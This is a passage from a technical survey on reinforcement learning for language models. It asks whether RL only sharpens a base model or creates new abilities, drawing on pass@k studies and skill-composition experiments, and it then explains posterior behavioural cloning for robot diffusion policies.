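Pretraining on harder problems had a similar effect. In another experiment, the pretraining problems had at most ten operations, except in one variant that included a trace of longer ones, and RL used problems with 11 to 14. RL helped most when about a fifth of the pretraining data came from the hardest part of the range, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. With more hard problems in pretraining, the final model was better still, but the gain from RL was smaller.

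Zhang, Neubig and Yue also compared mid-training plus RL with RL alone, using the same total computation. They estimate that a token in RL takes 5/3 as much computation as a token in ordinary training, because RL has to generate the text, run a reference copy of the model on it and then update the policy. Pretraining used problems with 2 to 10 operations, while mid-training and RL both used mainly problems with 11 to 14. On the hardest test problems, with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by RL did 10.8% better than RL alone.

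The best split of computation between mid-training and RL depended on the problems' difficulty and the metric. Spending 20% on RL gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while 80% was better for the hardest ones. With four or more times the original budget, RL alone gave the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, although the 80% mixture still had the highest pass@1. So at least for pass@128, more RL can make up for missing mid-training in this setting.

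### Do the habits cause the gains, or mark exposure to similar data?

The habits might cause the gains from RL, or they might only be a sign that a model has read a lot of material like the RL task. Evidence from the game Countdown favours the first explanation. The wrong-solution and placeholder tests show that the habits help even without correct answers, and the OpenWebMath test shows that they help even without practice at the game.

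The artificial word problems show that the habits are not always necessary. The solutions in that data go straight from step to step, with no failed attempts, yet RL worked well once the model had seen enough of the right material. A model that has never seen a kind of problem may need examples of it more than a habit of checking its work.

Part of Qwen's advantage on standard tests comes from having seen the problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, one of the tests used for OctoThinker. Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the problems word for word and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6%, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, the rate was 0% for all three. RL with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but only correct rewards brought reliable gains on newly generated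 arithmetic. Comparisons between Llama and Qwen on such benchmarks therefore mix reasoning ability with memory of the test. Gandhi and colleagues' comparison on Countdown doesn't depend on these benchmarks.

Strengthening a habit may not always improve performance. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) used RL to train an agent that carries out tasks through a computer's command line, and rewarded it for verification. The agent verified more often but did not succeed more often, and the study concludes that verification is correlated with success but does not directly cause it. The study did not change the initial policy, however, and Gandhi and colleagues expected the useful habits to differ between tasks.

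RL can also teach habits that supervised training did not supply. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses a simplified model that searches for a path through a graph. SFT on shortest paths, which contain no dead ends, may not teach the model how to back out of one, and this can make its search exponentially long. RL teaches efficient backtracking because the model runs into dead ends in its own attempts. This fits the finding that flawed solutions make good priming data. *R^3* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons in words about what a robot should do. Before RL, it trains the model on both successful and unsuccessful reasoning, since the failures still show partial progress and attempts to recover.

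Llama may have had these habits but rarely used them. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models can already backtrack and verify, and that models trained to reason mainly learn when to do so. It also cites a result in which a short opening word such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from RL in Qwen3.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly changed how likely a model was to produce a film quotation, a behaviour that involves no reasoning. RL with pass/fail rewards quickly made the behaviour reliable when they had first raised its probability by SFT, but failed when they had lowered it to almost zero. Among unmodified models, Qwen2-7B started at about 3.5%, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the quotation, while Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned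 it. With a reward for partial matches, RL could teach even behaviour that the base model almost never showed.

On this evidence, habits and exposure both matter because they affect the chance that an attempt at the RL task succeeds. Backtracking raises that chance in Countdown, and a few simple examples about schools raise it in the artificial word problems. Neither would necessarily help with a different task. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly advises developers to choose the starting model together with the task and the form of feedback. A stricter test of the habits would compare models that have the same pass@k before RL but differ in how much they backtrack. If the habits still predicted the gain from RL, coverage alone would not account for their effect. One possible explanation is that each training step has a stronger effect on other questions, as Cen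 and colleagues estimated.

Experiments with small models and artificial tasks can show that a factor can make a difference, because researchers know all of the model's training data and can change one thing at a time. They are much less useful for estimating how large that difference is in practice. The models of Zhang, Neubig and Yue had a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and were pretrained only on arithmetic. One percent of their pretraining data was about 100 million tokens. One percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek-R1 would be 148 billion, more than most specialised subjects could ever supply. The experiments held the total amount of pretraining fixed, so they don't show whether RL needs a certain share of relevant data or a certain number of examples.

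## Can reinforcement learning exceed what the initial model could already do?

In the experiments in the previous sections, the gain from RL is linked to behaviour that the initial policy already shows occasionally. Some researchers go further and argue that the initial policy sets a ceiling, so RL can make a model more reliable but can't extend what it can do. Others have used RL to train models to solve problems that the initial model failed to solve in a thousand attempts.

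The disagreement mixes three claims about RL. The first is that RL only sharpens, shifting probability towards answers the initial model could already produce. The second is that RL combines skills the model already has into procedures it almost never produced. The third is that RL creates skills when the model lacked even their parts.

Sharpening individual skills can also let a model combine them reliably. Suppose a problem takes two steps, and the base model independently gets each right once in a thousand attempts. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 81% of the time. RL has only sharpened the individual steps, but the model appears to have gained a new ability if we measure only complete solutions.

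*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a policy's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts, and counts RL as expanding the boundary only if it adds a problem to that set. But a language model gives every token some probability, however small, so unless the sampling rule cuts off unlikely tokens, unlimited attempts would eventually produce any answer, and training could add nothing to the set. A more useful test is whether the trained model solves problems that the initial model can't solve in a practical number of attempts.

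### Sharpening without outside feedback

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of sharpening to explain how a model can improve by training on its own outputs without feedback on which ones are right. Such training can't add information that the model doesn't have. But language models are often better at judging an answer than at producing one, so a model may hold knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. The paper defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it rates highest. In the simplest version, the rating is the response's log probability under the base model.

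Ordinary sampling doesn't reliably find the most probable response. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, and starts with token B 40% of the time and then always continues the same way. Choosing the most likely token at each step gives a response with a 6% probability, although the response that starts with B has a 40% probability. For long responses, finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given response is easy.

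One method finetunes the model on its own Best-of-N responses, using log probability as the score. Another uses RL with the same score as the reward. In tests of seven models on six tasks, the most probable of 50 responses was often more accurate than the response produced by choosing the most likely token at each step.

In RL with a checker, every verdict brings in information from outside the model, so the argument that self-training can't add information doesn't apply. If RL with a checker still only sharpens, there must be another reason, such as the way it explores.

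### The base model overtakes the RL-trained model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pass@k before and after RL, with k up to 128 on most mathematics tests and 1,024 on some of the hardest. The mathematics models, which had gone straight from pretraining to RL, were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two other Qwen-based models with strong AIME results. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to olympiad problems. For programming, the paper compared two RL-trained models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to the finetuned models from which their RL had started. It made the same comparison for a 7B model on visual mathematics problems.

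In all three areas, the RL-trained model was ahead with one attempt per problem (k = 1), in two cases by nearly 30 points, but the base model passed it once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

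Yue and colleagues also ran their own RL, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems using GRPO with groups of eight. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256, in percent, on those problems and on 821 similar ones they kept out of training.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
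| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but by only about three points on the new problems, so most of the later progress was specific to the training problems. Pass@256 fell on both sets, by two points on the training problems and by more than four on the new ones. Five other RL algorithms, including PPO and DAPO, gave similar results, raising pass@1 on the training problems to between 24% and 31% and leaving pass@256 within two points of the base model's.

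Two changes to the training did not stop the base model from overtaking the trained one as the number of attempts per question grew. Training with 32 answers per question instead of eight raised pass@128, though that run lasted only 220 steps, so its pass@1 had not yet levelled off. Adding a KL penalty, which might be expected to preserve the base model's range of answers, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

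DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, clearly beat its base model at every k. A 7B network can therefore be more capable than this base model, but RL didn't produce that improvement in these experiments.

Two smaller tests agree with the sharpening claim. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before RL but solved afterwards. Given 64 sampled attempts per problem, the model before RL solved all 29, and 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. *What Broke & Why* reports that RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more problems at pass@64. That test had only 30 problems, so a single problem moves pass@64 by more than three points, and the result is much less decisive than the paper suggests.

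### From a crossing to a ceiling

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds the abilities of the RL-trained one. Their curves support that conclusion only with three further premises:

1. Pass@k at large k measures reasoning and not lucky final answers.
2. The RL runs were long and exploratory enough to show what RL can do.
3. A model that solves fewer problems in 256 attempts has lost ability and not just variety.

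Lucky answers probably don't explain the crossing, though they are a serious worry on some tests. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the curves also cross for programming, where it is much harder to be right by luck. Zhang, Neubig and Yue counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, and they also found no gain in pass@128 on problems like those in pretraining.

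The second premise is much weaker. The 450 steps with eight answers per question are a small fraction of the training that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the run with 32 answers per question suggests that more exploration raises pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and leave open whether RL at a larger scale could surpass the base model.

As for the third premise, a small drop in the success rate can make a model seem unable to solve a problem it could solve before. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, its pass@256 is 99.4%. If RL makes the model favour another approach that usually fails, and the success rate drops to 0.1%, pass@256 falls to 23%. The model may still be able to carry out the right approach, but it rarely starts on it. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the RL-trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied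 as the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model stayed ahead, so lost variety explains at most part of the gap. Raising the temperature is a crude remedy, though, because it also makes the model more random at the steps it has learned to get right.

Even a real loss of ability would not prove that RL cannot exceed the initial model, because pass@256 is a net figure and falls if RL loses 40 problems and gains 20. Comparing the lists of problems each model solved is a better test. The RL model solved one problem that the initial model did not among about 50 programming problems, and none on AIME.

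Yue and colleagues also use perplexity to argue that the RL-trained model's solutions were already present in the base model. A model's perplexity on a text is low when it assigns the tokens high probability on average. The base model's perplexity on the RL-trained model's solutions was as low as on its own more typical answers. The test covered only two AIME problems, however, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step that the base model would almost never take. If the base model gave one crucial token in a 1,000-token solution a one-in-a-million chance, and the other tokens typical probabilities, that token would raise the perplexity by only 1.4%.

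Bansal and colleagues attribute the narrowing to SFT. When they applied GRPO to their 1B model after SFT, pass@1 on GSM8K rose and pass@32 fell slightly, but both rose when they applied GRPO directly to the same pretraining checkpoint. They suggest that after SFT the model has already seen solutions to the training questions, so RL mostly refines what it knows. This can't be the whole explanation, since the mathematics models of Yue and colleagues had no SFT and the curves still crossed. The starting models also differed in strength. Qwen2.5-7B already had a pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH-500, which left almost nothing to gain.

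### Longer training runs

The best-known challenge to the ceiling is *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model cannot solve however extensively it is sampled. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the evidence comes specifically from puzzles about two-dimensional figures made of letters, on which the base model did poorly. The paper adds that such results often come from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell how RL found a new strategy.

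In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5B model with reinforcement learning for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. It sampled 16 or 32 answers per question at a high temperature. When progress stalled, it restarted the optimiser and replaced the reference copy used by the KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy. Average pass@1 improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

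These resets may be one reason a KL penalty helped NVIDIA and hurt Yue and colleagues, whose penalty was also ten times as strong. But NVIDIA's gains don't rule out a ceiling, because sharpening raises pass@1 too. NVIDIA's model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before RL began, so it may already have had a wide range of good behaviour to sharpen.

Longer training also helped in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*. After a run appeared to level off, 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% on a lenient measure meant to exclude gains from better formatting. The paper describes this as a modest gain in reasoning on top of a much larger effect of learning the answer format.

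*KARL* (2026) reports the best score among k attempts, for k up to 16, for agents that answer questions by searching document collections. After three rounds of RL on a biomedical benchmark, this score had risen at every k, and the trained model did better with two attempts than the initial model, GLM 4.5 Air, did with 16. On a different benchmark, the trained model solved, at least once, 37.2% of the questions that the initial model had failed in all 16 attempts. The researchers had not trained on any of these questions, because they kept only questions with both successes and failures.

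The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that solves a question 4% of the time will fail it 16 times in a row in about half of all cases. Another 16 attempts from the unchanged model would therefore also have solved some of the questions it had failed. The trained model's advantage with two attempts over the initial model with 16 is harder to explain away. The curves might still cross at a much larger k, since many in the study by Yue and colleagues did so only when k reached the tens or hundreds.

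### Problems that the initial model never solves

A more direct test uses tasks on which the initial model has no measurable success. Sun and colleagues ran such a test with Manufactoria, a puzzle game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured marks on their tapes. They turned the game into a small programming language that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and wrote new puzzles for it. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

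Plain GRPO made no progress because every program scored zero. Sun and colleagues then replaced the pass/fail reward with the share of test cases that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with hardly any program passing every test. They then switched back to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the rate climbed abruptly, and the trained model solved practically all the test puzzles.

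A model can score 0% at pass@128 and still have a small chance of success. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would fail all 12,800 attempts in the test 88% of the time. With 48 questions per step and 16 answers per question, 450 steps of RL produce about 346,000 programs, enough to find successes that the evaluation is too small to detect. But plain GRPO stalled, so the number of attempts alone wasn't enough to solve the problem.

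Partial credit does not always make a task learnable. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studies graph search problems that the base model never solves. Finer-grained rewards, better assignment of credit to individual steps and incentives for variety all failed. Adding easy versions of the problem to the RL data worked consistently, because the model solved some of those and could build on them. Partial rewards probably help only if some attempts earn more than others and the better ones lead towards a full solution.

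Qu's experiment shows how sharply the result can depend on a few rare successes. The task was to apply two to four operations in sequence to a five-digit string. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Qu trained every model in the table to perform both operations separately with near-perfect accuracy, gave some worked examples of whole sequences, and then ran 150 steps of GRPO. The table gives results in percent on 150 new problems.

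| Model | Worked sequences before RL | Pass@1 before and after RL | Pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |

Without worked sequences, neither Gemma nor Qwen succeeded in 9,600 attempts before RL. Qu then found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training questions at least once in 64 attempts each. That is roughly one success in 20,000 attempts, which was enough for RL to start. After RL, Gemma's pass@1 and pass@64 were nearly equal, so it solved each problem either almost always or almost never.

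In the lower two rows, the same algorithm affects the same model differently depending on the number of worked sequences. After 100 sequences, RL raised pass@64 by 30 points, which would not be expected if RL only sharpened the model. After 300, the model could already solve most of the problems before RL, which mainly made it reliable.

### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a language model to predict the output of individual string functions. RL on combinations of two functions then taught the model to work out combinations it had not seen, including some with more than two functions. This ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues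 argue that the conclusion drawn from pass@k holds only on tasks where the base model already does well.

A model with general pretraining may already have learned to combine functions, in which case RL might only have amplified that habit. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ruled this out in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar. Each rule in the grammar lets a letter stand for a longer string, as b might stand for dff. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of single replacements, both from letter to string and from string to letter. In the RL task, the model had to shrink a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only for ending on the right letter in the right format.

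On the harder problems, replacing one string at a time takes more than 256 tokens, so the model needs shortcuts that merge several replacements. If ae shrinks to c and bc shrinks to a, then bae can shrink to a in one step. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested five difficulty levels with 16 problems each. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the RL-trained model solved problems within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts became more common only after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single replacements by about step 12,500. A run as short as the one in which Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall would have ended long before shortcuts became more common.

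The grammar lets a program classify every step, so the researchers could also see how RL achieved this. They compared GRPO with repeated SFT on the model's own successful answers. SFT improved the model faster at first and then levelled off. The SFT model tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid, because SFT trains the model to imitate successful answers in full, including steps that broke the rules but happened to do no harm. GRPO also makes steps less likely if they are common in failed answers to the same question, which gradually removed the invalid shortcuts.

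Shortcuts also emerged earlier and more strongly when the pretraining data often contained several shrinking steps in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the share of shrinking steps the same but broke up the runs, the effect mostly disappeared. So the initial model needed practice with the procedure that the shortcuts shorten, though it didn't need to know the shortcuts themselves.

The 256-token limit weakens the conclusion somewhat. The zeros show that the pretrained model did not find short solutions, but with more tokens it might have solved some of the problems one replacement at a time. Learning to compress a long procedure is still a gain in ability, but a different one from learning to solve a problem that the model could not have solved at any length.

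Qwen3-4B gave a similar result on simplifying logic circuits. SFT taught it to remove one gate at a time, and then GRPO rewarded only correct final answers. Before RL, the model rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it was tested with 16 attempts on 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels, and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them as difficulty increased. It also used one valid shortcut that neither SFT nor the RL tasks had required, and applied it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

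To teach a model to combine skills, RL apparently has to use tasks that require combining them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that mastered two mathematical skills separately through RL usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems so that the second depends on the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4B model averaged 69.4% accuracy after training on these pairs, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. A 30B model averaged 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. These averages are over single attempts, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the chains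 with many tries.

Models also learn some combinations of skills more easily than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented solutions to the number puzzle Countdown as trees, in which each branch is a smaller calculation. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes that were new to them. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained weak on trees that grow mainly to the right.

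In other results, RL seems more to select among strategies the model already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models trained with SFT to reason forwards, backwards or in a random mixture of the two, on problems that each suit one direction better. RL extended each single-strategy model's skill to longer problems, but accuracy then stalled at about 60% for the forward model and 50% for the backward one, with little improvement on problems that suited the other direction. The model that knew both strategies learned which to use, but the single-strategy models did not learn the missing one through RL, even though it would have earned more reward.

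### When a part is missing

There is much less evidence that RL alone can create a skill from nothing. Qu also trained three models on only one of the two string operations. After RL, all three still failed every problem that needed both, even with 100 worked sequences containing the missing operation. With 300 such sequences, the models succeeded occasionally, and RL then raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. They still almost always failed when Qu asked for the missing operation by itself, so testing skills separately can miss what a model can do within a longer solution.

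*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that RL can help create abilities, but attributes them to whatever makes new behaviour reachable, such as search, interaction with an environment or new information. The Manufactoria result fits this account, because the test cases showed which failed programs were closer to working. So does the experiment by Clay and colleagues, in which RL with partial credit taught a model a rare film quotation. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues applies when RL has no such help.

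A developer can also provide some of this help by choosing which tasks to train on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend RL on tasks that the model usually fails on the first attempt but solves within many attempts, and repeating the selection as training goes on. Problems that the model never solves at the start can enter the RL data later, once practice on easier ones has made occasional success possible. Pass@k measured once, before RL begins, is a weak guide to how far the model can improve this way.

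## Why a cloned robot policy can leave out actions that finetuning needs

Well-chosen tasks and rewards can help RL reach behaviour that the initial policy rarely shows. A developer can also change pretraining so that the initial policy shows this behaviour more often. This matters most for robots, which often learn from a handful of demonstrations and then get only a few hundred attempts at a task. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that behavioural cloning can leave a necessary action out of the policy completely. They propose posterior behavioural cloning (PostBC), which is meant to keep such actions in the policy without making it worse before finetuning.

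### Demonstrator action coverage

A demonstrator doesn't always do the same thing in the same situation. A person moving cups may usually grasp them by the rim and occasionally by the handle, and the occasional grasp may be the better one. Wagenmaker and colleagues measure how well a policy keeps all of these choices. A policy π has demonstrator action coverage with parameter γ if, in every state s and for every action a,

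π(a | s) ≥ γ · π_demo(a | s),

where π_demo is the demonstrator's own policy. High γ is good, and the highest possible value is 1, when the two policies are identical. With γ = 0.1, an action that the demonstrator takes 20% of the time has a probability of at least 2% under the policy. Seeing that action takes at most ten times as many attempts from the policy as from the demonstrator. So 1/γ works like the coverage coefficient, but for single actions and with the demonstrator as the target. If γ is zero, the policy never takes some action that the demonstrator sometimes takes.

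### How cloning drops an action

With a finite number of states and actions, cloning amounts to counting. Let T(s) be the number of times the demonstrations visit state s, and T(s,a) the number of times the demonstrator took action a there. The clone sets

π(a | s) = T(s,a) ÷ T(s),

and chooses at random in states that the demonstrations never visit. In any state they do visit, an action that nobody recorded gets a probability of zero.

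A clone that leaves out actions can still perform well on average. With T demonstrations of H steps each and S possible states, its expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the order of H²S·log T ÷ T. No method that learns only from the demonstrations can guarantee a much smaller gap, so you can't tell from the clone's score before finetuning that an action is missing.

Wagenmaker and colleagues use an example with one step and three actions to prove that a missing action can keep finetuning from finding the best policy. The demonstrator takes action 1 in 96% of cases and actions 2 and 3 in 2% each. Either action 2 or action 3 earns a reward of 1, depending on the version of the task, and the other two actions earn nothing. With 16 demonstrations, there is a 52% chance that neither rare action appears. The clone then always takes action 1, so every attempt during finetuning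 earns zero and gives no information about which rare action is rewarded. Any algorithm that learns from these attempts falls short of the best policy by at least half of the maximum reward in one of the two versions, however many attempts it makes.

The result is compatible with the theorem of Chen and colleagues that next-token training usually gives good coverage. The missing actions make up 4% of the demonstrator's behaviour, so the coverage profile is only 4% however large N is. This looks good even though all of the reward lies in that 4%, because the profile measures how much of the demonstrator's behaviour a policy misses, not how valuable that behaviour is. Better optimisation wouldn't help, because the clone already fits the recorded data perfectly.

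The theorem applies only to algorithms that learn from the clone's own attempts. An RL method that adds random actions could find the good action, though with drawbacks. A real diffusion policy also doesn't give any movement a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a million is effectively zero for a robot that can make 100 attempts.

### Why diffusion policies come out narrow

Diffusion policies often lose the variety in a demonstrator's actions, even though they can represent several different actions for the same situation. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*. A recording contains one action for each moment, and camera images and joint positions almost never repeat exactly, so the dataset almost never shows two different actions for the same observation. A demonstrator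 who sometimes goes left and sometimes right would produce the same kind of data as one who always goes left from one position and always goes right from a position a millimetre away. A flexible enough network, trained for long enough, memorises the single recorded action for each observation.

They tested this with an artificial task in which every observation has four separate ranges of valid actions, and the demonstrator chooses each equally often. When the training set had 1,000 observations with one action each, the policy produced only one of the four options at a given training observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 found hardly any more. When it had 10 observations with 100 actions each, the policy chose all four equally often. With 100,000 examples, one action per observation was enough, because the network began to generalise from neighbouring observations. The narrowness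 therefore comes from sparse data, which agrees with the theory of Wagenmaker and colleagues.

In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026), actions drawn from one pretrained robot policy clustered tightly, while actions pooled from three policies trained separately on the same data spread much more widely. A single policy's actions can therefore vary little even when the data don't determine which action to take, and comparing several policies can reveal this. PostBC uses the same effect.

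### Why uniform random noise is a poor remedy

Having the policy take a random action some small share α of the time avoids zero probabilities, but it also adds noise in states where the clone already acts correctly. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each with four possible actions of which only one is right, and the clone always chooses the right one. With α = 1%, the success rate falls from 100% to 69%. Yet an action that the clone never takes gets a probability of only 0.25%, so the robot tries it about once in 400 visits to the state.

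Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. Let ε be the shortfall that the clone's guarantee allows. On some tasks, a policy with uniform noise can stay within ε only if α is at most 32ε, and γ is then at most 64ε/A, where A is the number of actions. More demonstrations make ε smaller, which lowers both limits, so the noisy policy takes longer to find an action that the clone dropped.

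In the proof, half of the episodes require an exact sequence of actions, which limits the noise. The others start in one of many states, some of them rare, including one that comes up about once in T episodes. There is at least a 9% chance that the demonstrations contain this state exactly once, with the worse of two actions that the demonstrator chooses equally often. The clone then leaves out the better action. Because the state is rare, this omission reduces the reward very little. The proof therefore shows that uniform noise gives poor coverage in the worst case, but not that it makes finetuning fail in practice.

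### The posterior policy

PostBC adds variety only where the demonstrations leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. It starts by treating every possible set of action probabilities for a state as equally likely, and the demonstrations then make some sets more plausible than others. Cloning picks the most plausible set, while the posterior policy averages over all of them, weighted by plausibility.

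With two actions, let p be the unknown probability that the demonstrator takes action 1. If the only recorded visit shows action 1, the plausibility of each value of p is proportional to p. The most plausible value is p = 1, so the clone always takes action 1. The average is the integral of p² from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of p, which is (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3. For any number of actions A, the same calculation gives

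π_post(a | s) = (T(s,a) + 1) ÷ (T(s) + A).

The clone would act this way if the demonstrations contained one extra example of every action in that state. The two policies compare as follows in an example with four actions.

| Recorded choices in the state | Clone | Posterior policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| Action 1, 5 times out of 5 | 100%, 0, 0, 0 | 66.7%, 11.1%, 11.1%, 11.1% |
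| Action 1, 500 times out of 500 | 100%, 0, 0, 0 | 99.4%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.2% |

After five visits, the posterior probabilities are 6/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/9. Five identical choices are weak evidence that the demonstrator never does anything else, so the other actions keep a reasonable chance. After 500 visits the evidence is strong and the two policies almost agree.

Giving up a third of the probability after five visits could still hurt performance, so PostBC mixes a small amount of the posterior policy into the clone. The share of the posterior policy is 1 ÷ max(A, H, log(HT)). With 4 actions, 10 steps and 100 demonstrations, that is 10%, so each action missing after five visits gets a probability of about 1.1%. (The exact theorem adds more than one imaginary example per action when the dataset is large, which raises this figure somewhat.)

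Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this mixture has the same performance guarantee as the clone, up to a constant factor. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the mixture's γ is about 1/(A + H) for actions the demonstrator takes with probability up to about 1/A. In the example, the mixture takes such an action at least about one fourteenth as often as the demonstrator. This lower bound is weaker for more common actions, but the demonstrations are also more likely to contain them.

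The extra variety lowers performance so little because the policy seldom reaches states with sparse data. If a state comes up in a share w of episodes, T demonstrations contain it about wT times, and the difference between the posterior policy and the clone shrinks roughly as 1/(wT). The policy reaches the state in about a share w of its own episodes, so the expected drop in performance is about w × 1/(wT) = 1/T, whatever w is. Summed over all states and steps, this drop is no larger than the error that the clone's guarantee already allows. Uniform noise, by contrast, lowers performance by α in every state, including the common ones.

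They also prove that no method with the clone's performance guarantee can achieve a γ much larger than (log T)/A. The demonstrator might have a very rare second choice that probably doesn't appear in the data. To cover it, the policy has to give some probability to every action that could be that choice, and the performance guarantee limits the total probability it can give to those actions. PostBC is therefore close to the best possible when the task has no more steps than actions.

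### From counts to robot movements

Robot actions are continuous, so a policy can't count them. Wagenmaker and colleagues first work out a simple case in which the demonstrator's actions in a state follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known variance σ². If the unknown mean has a standard normal distribution before any data arrive, the posterior policy is the clone plus random noise of variance

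σ² ÷ (σ² + T(s)).

With σ² = 1, the added variance is 0.5 after one recorded action and 0.01 after 99. They also show that a developer can draw samples from this posterior by repeatedly fitting a predictor to randomly disturbed copies of the data. This leads to a practical algorithm:

1. Make several copies of the dataset by drawing from it with replacement, so that each copy repeats some demonstrations and omits others.
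2. Train one simple network on each copy to predict the demonstrator's action. Together they form an ensemble.
3. At each recorded state, measure how much the predictions differ. The networks tend to agree where there are many similar recordings and disagree where there are few.
4. Train the diffusion policy in the ordinary way, but add fresh random noise to the recorded action every time an example comes up. The noise has the same covariance as the ensemble's predictions, times an adjustable weight.

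The method needs no rewards or RL during pretraining. The ensembles had 5 networks for Libero, a simulator of household tasks, and 10 to 100 for Robomimic, a simulator of robot-arm tasks. A noise weight of 1 typically worked well. Too much noise lowered success both before and after finetuning.

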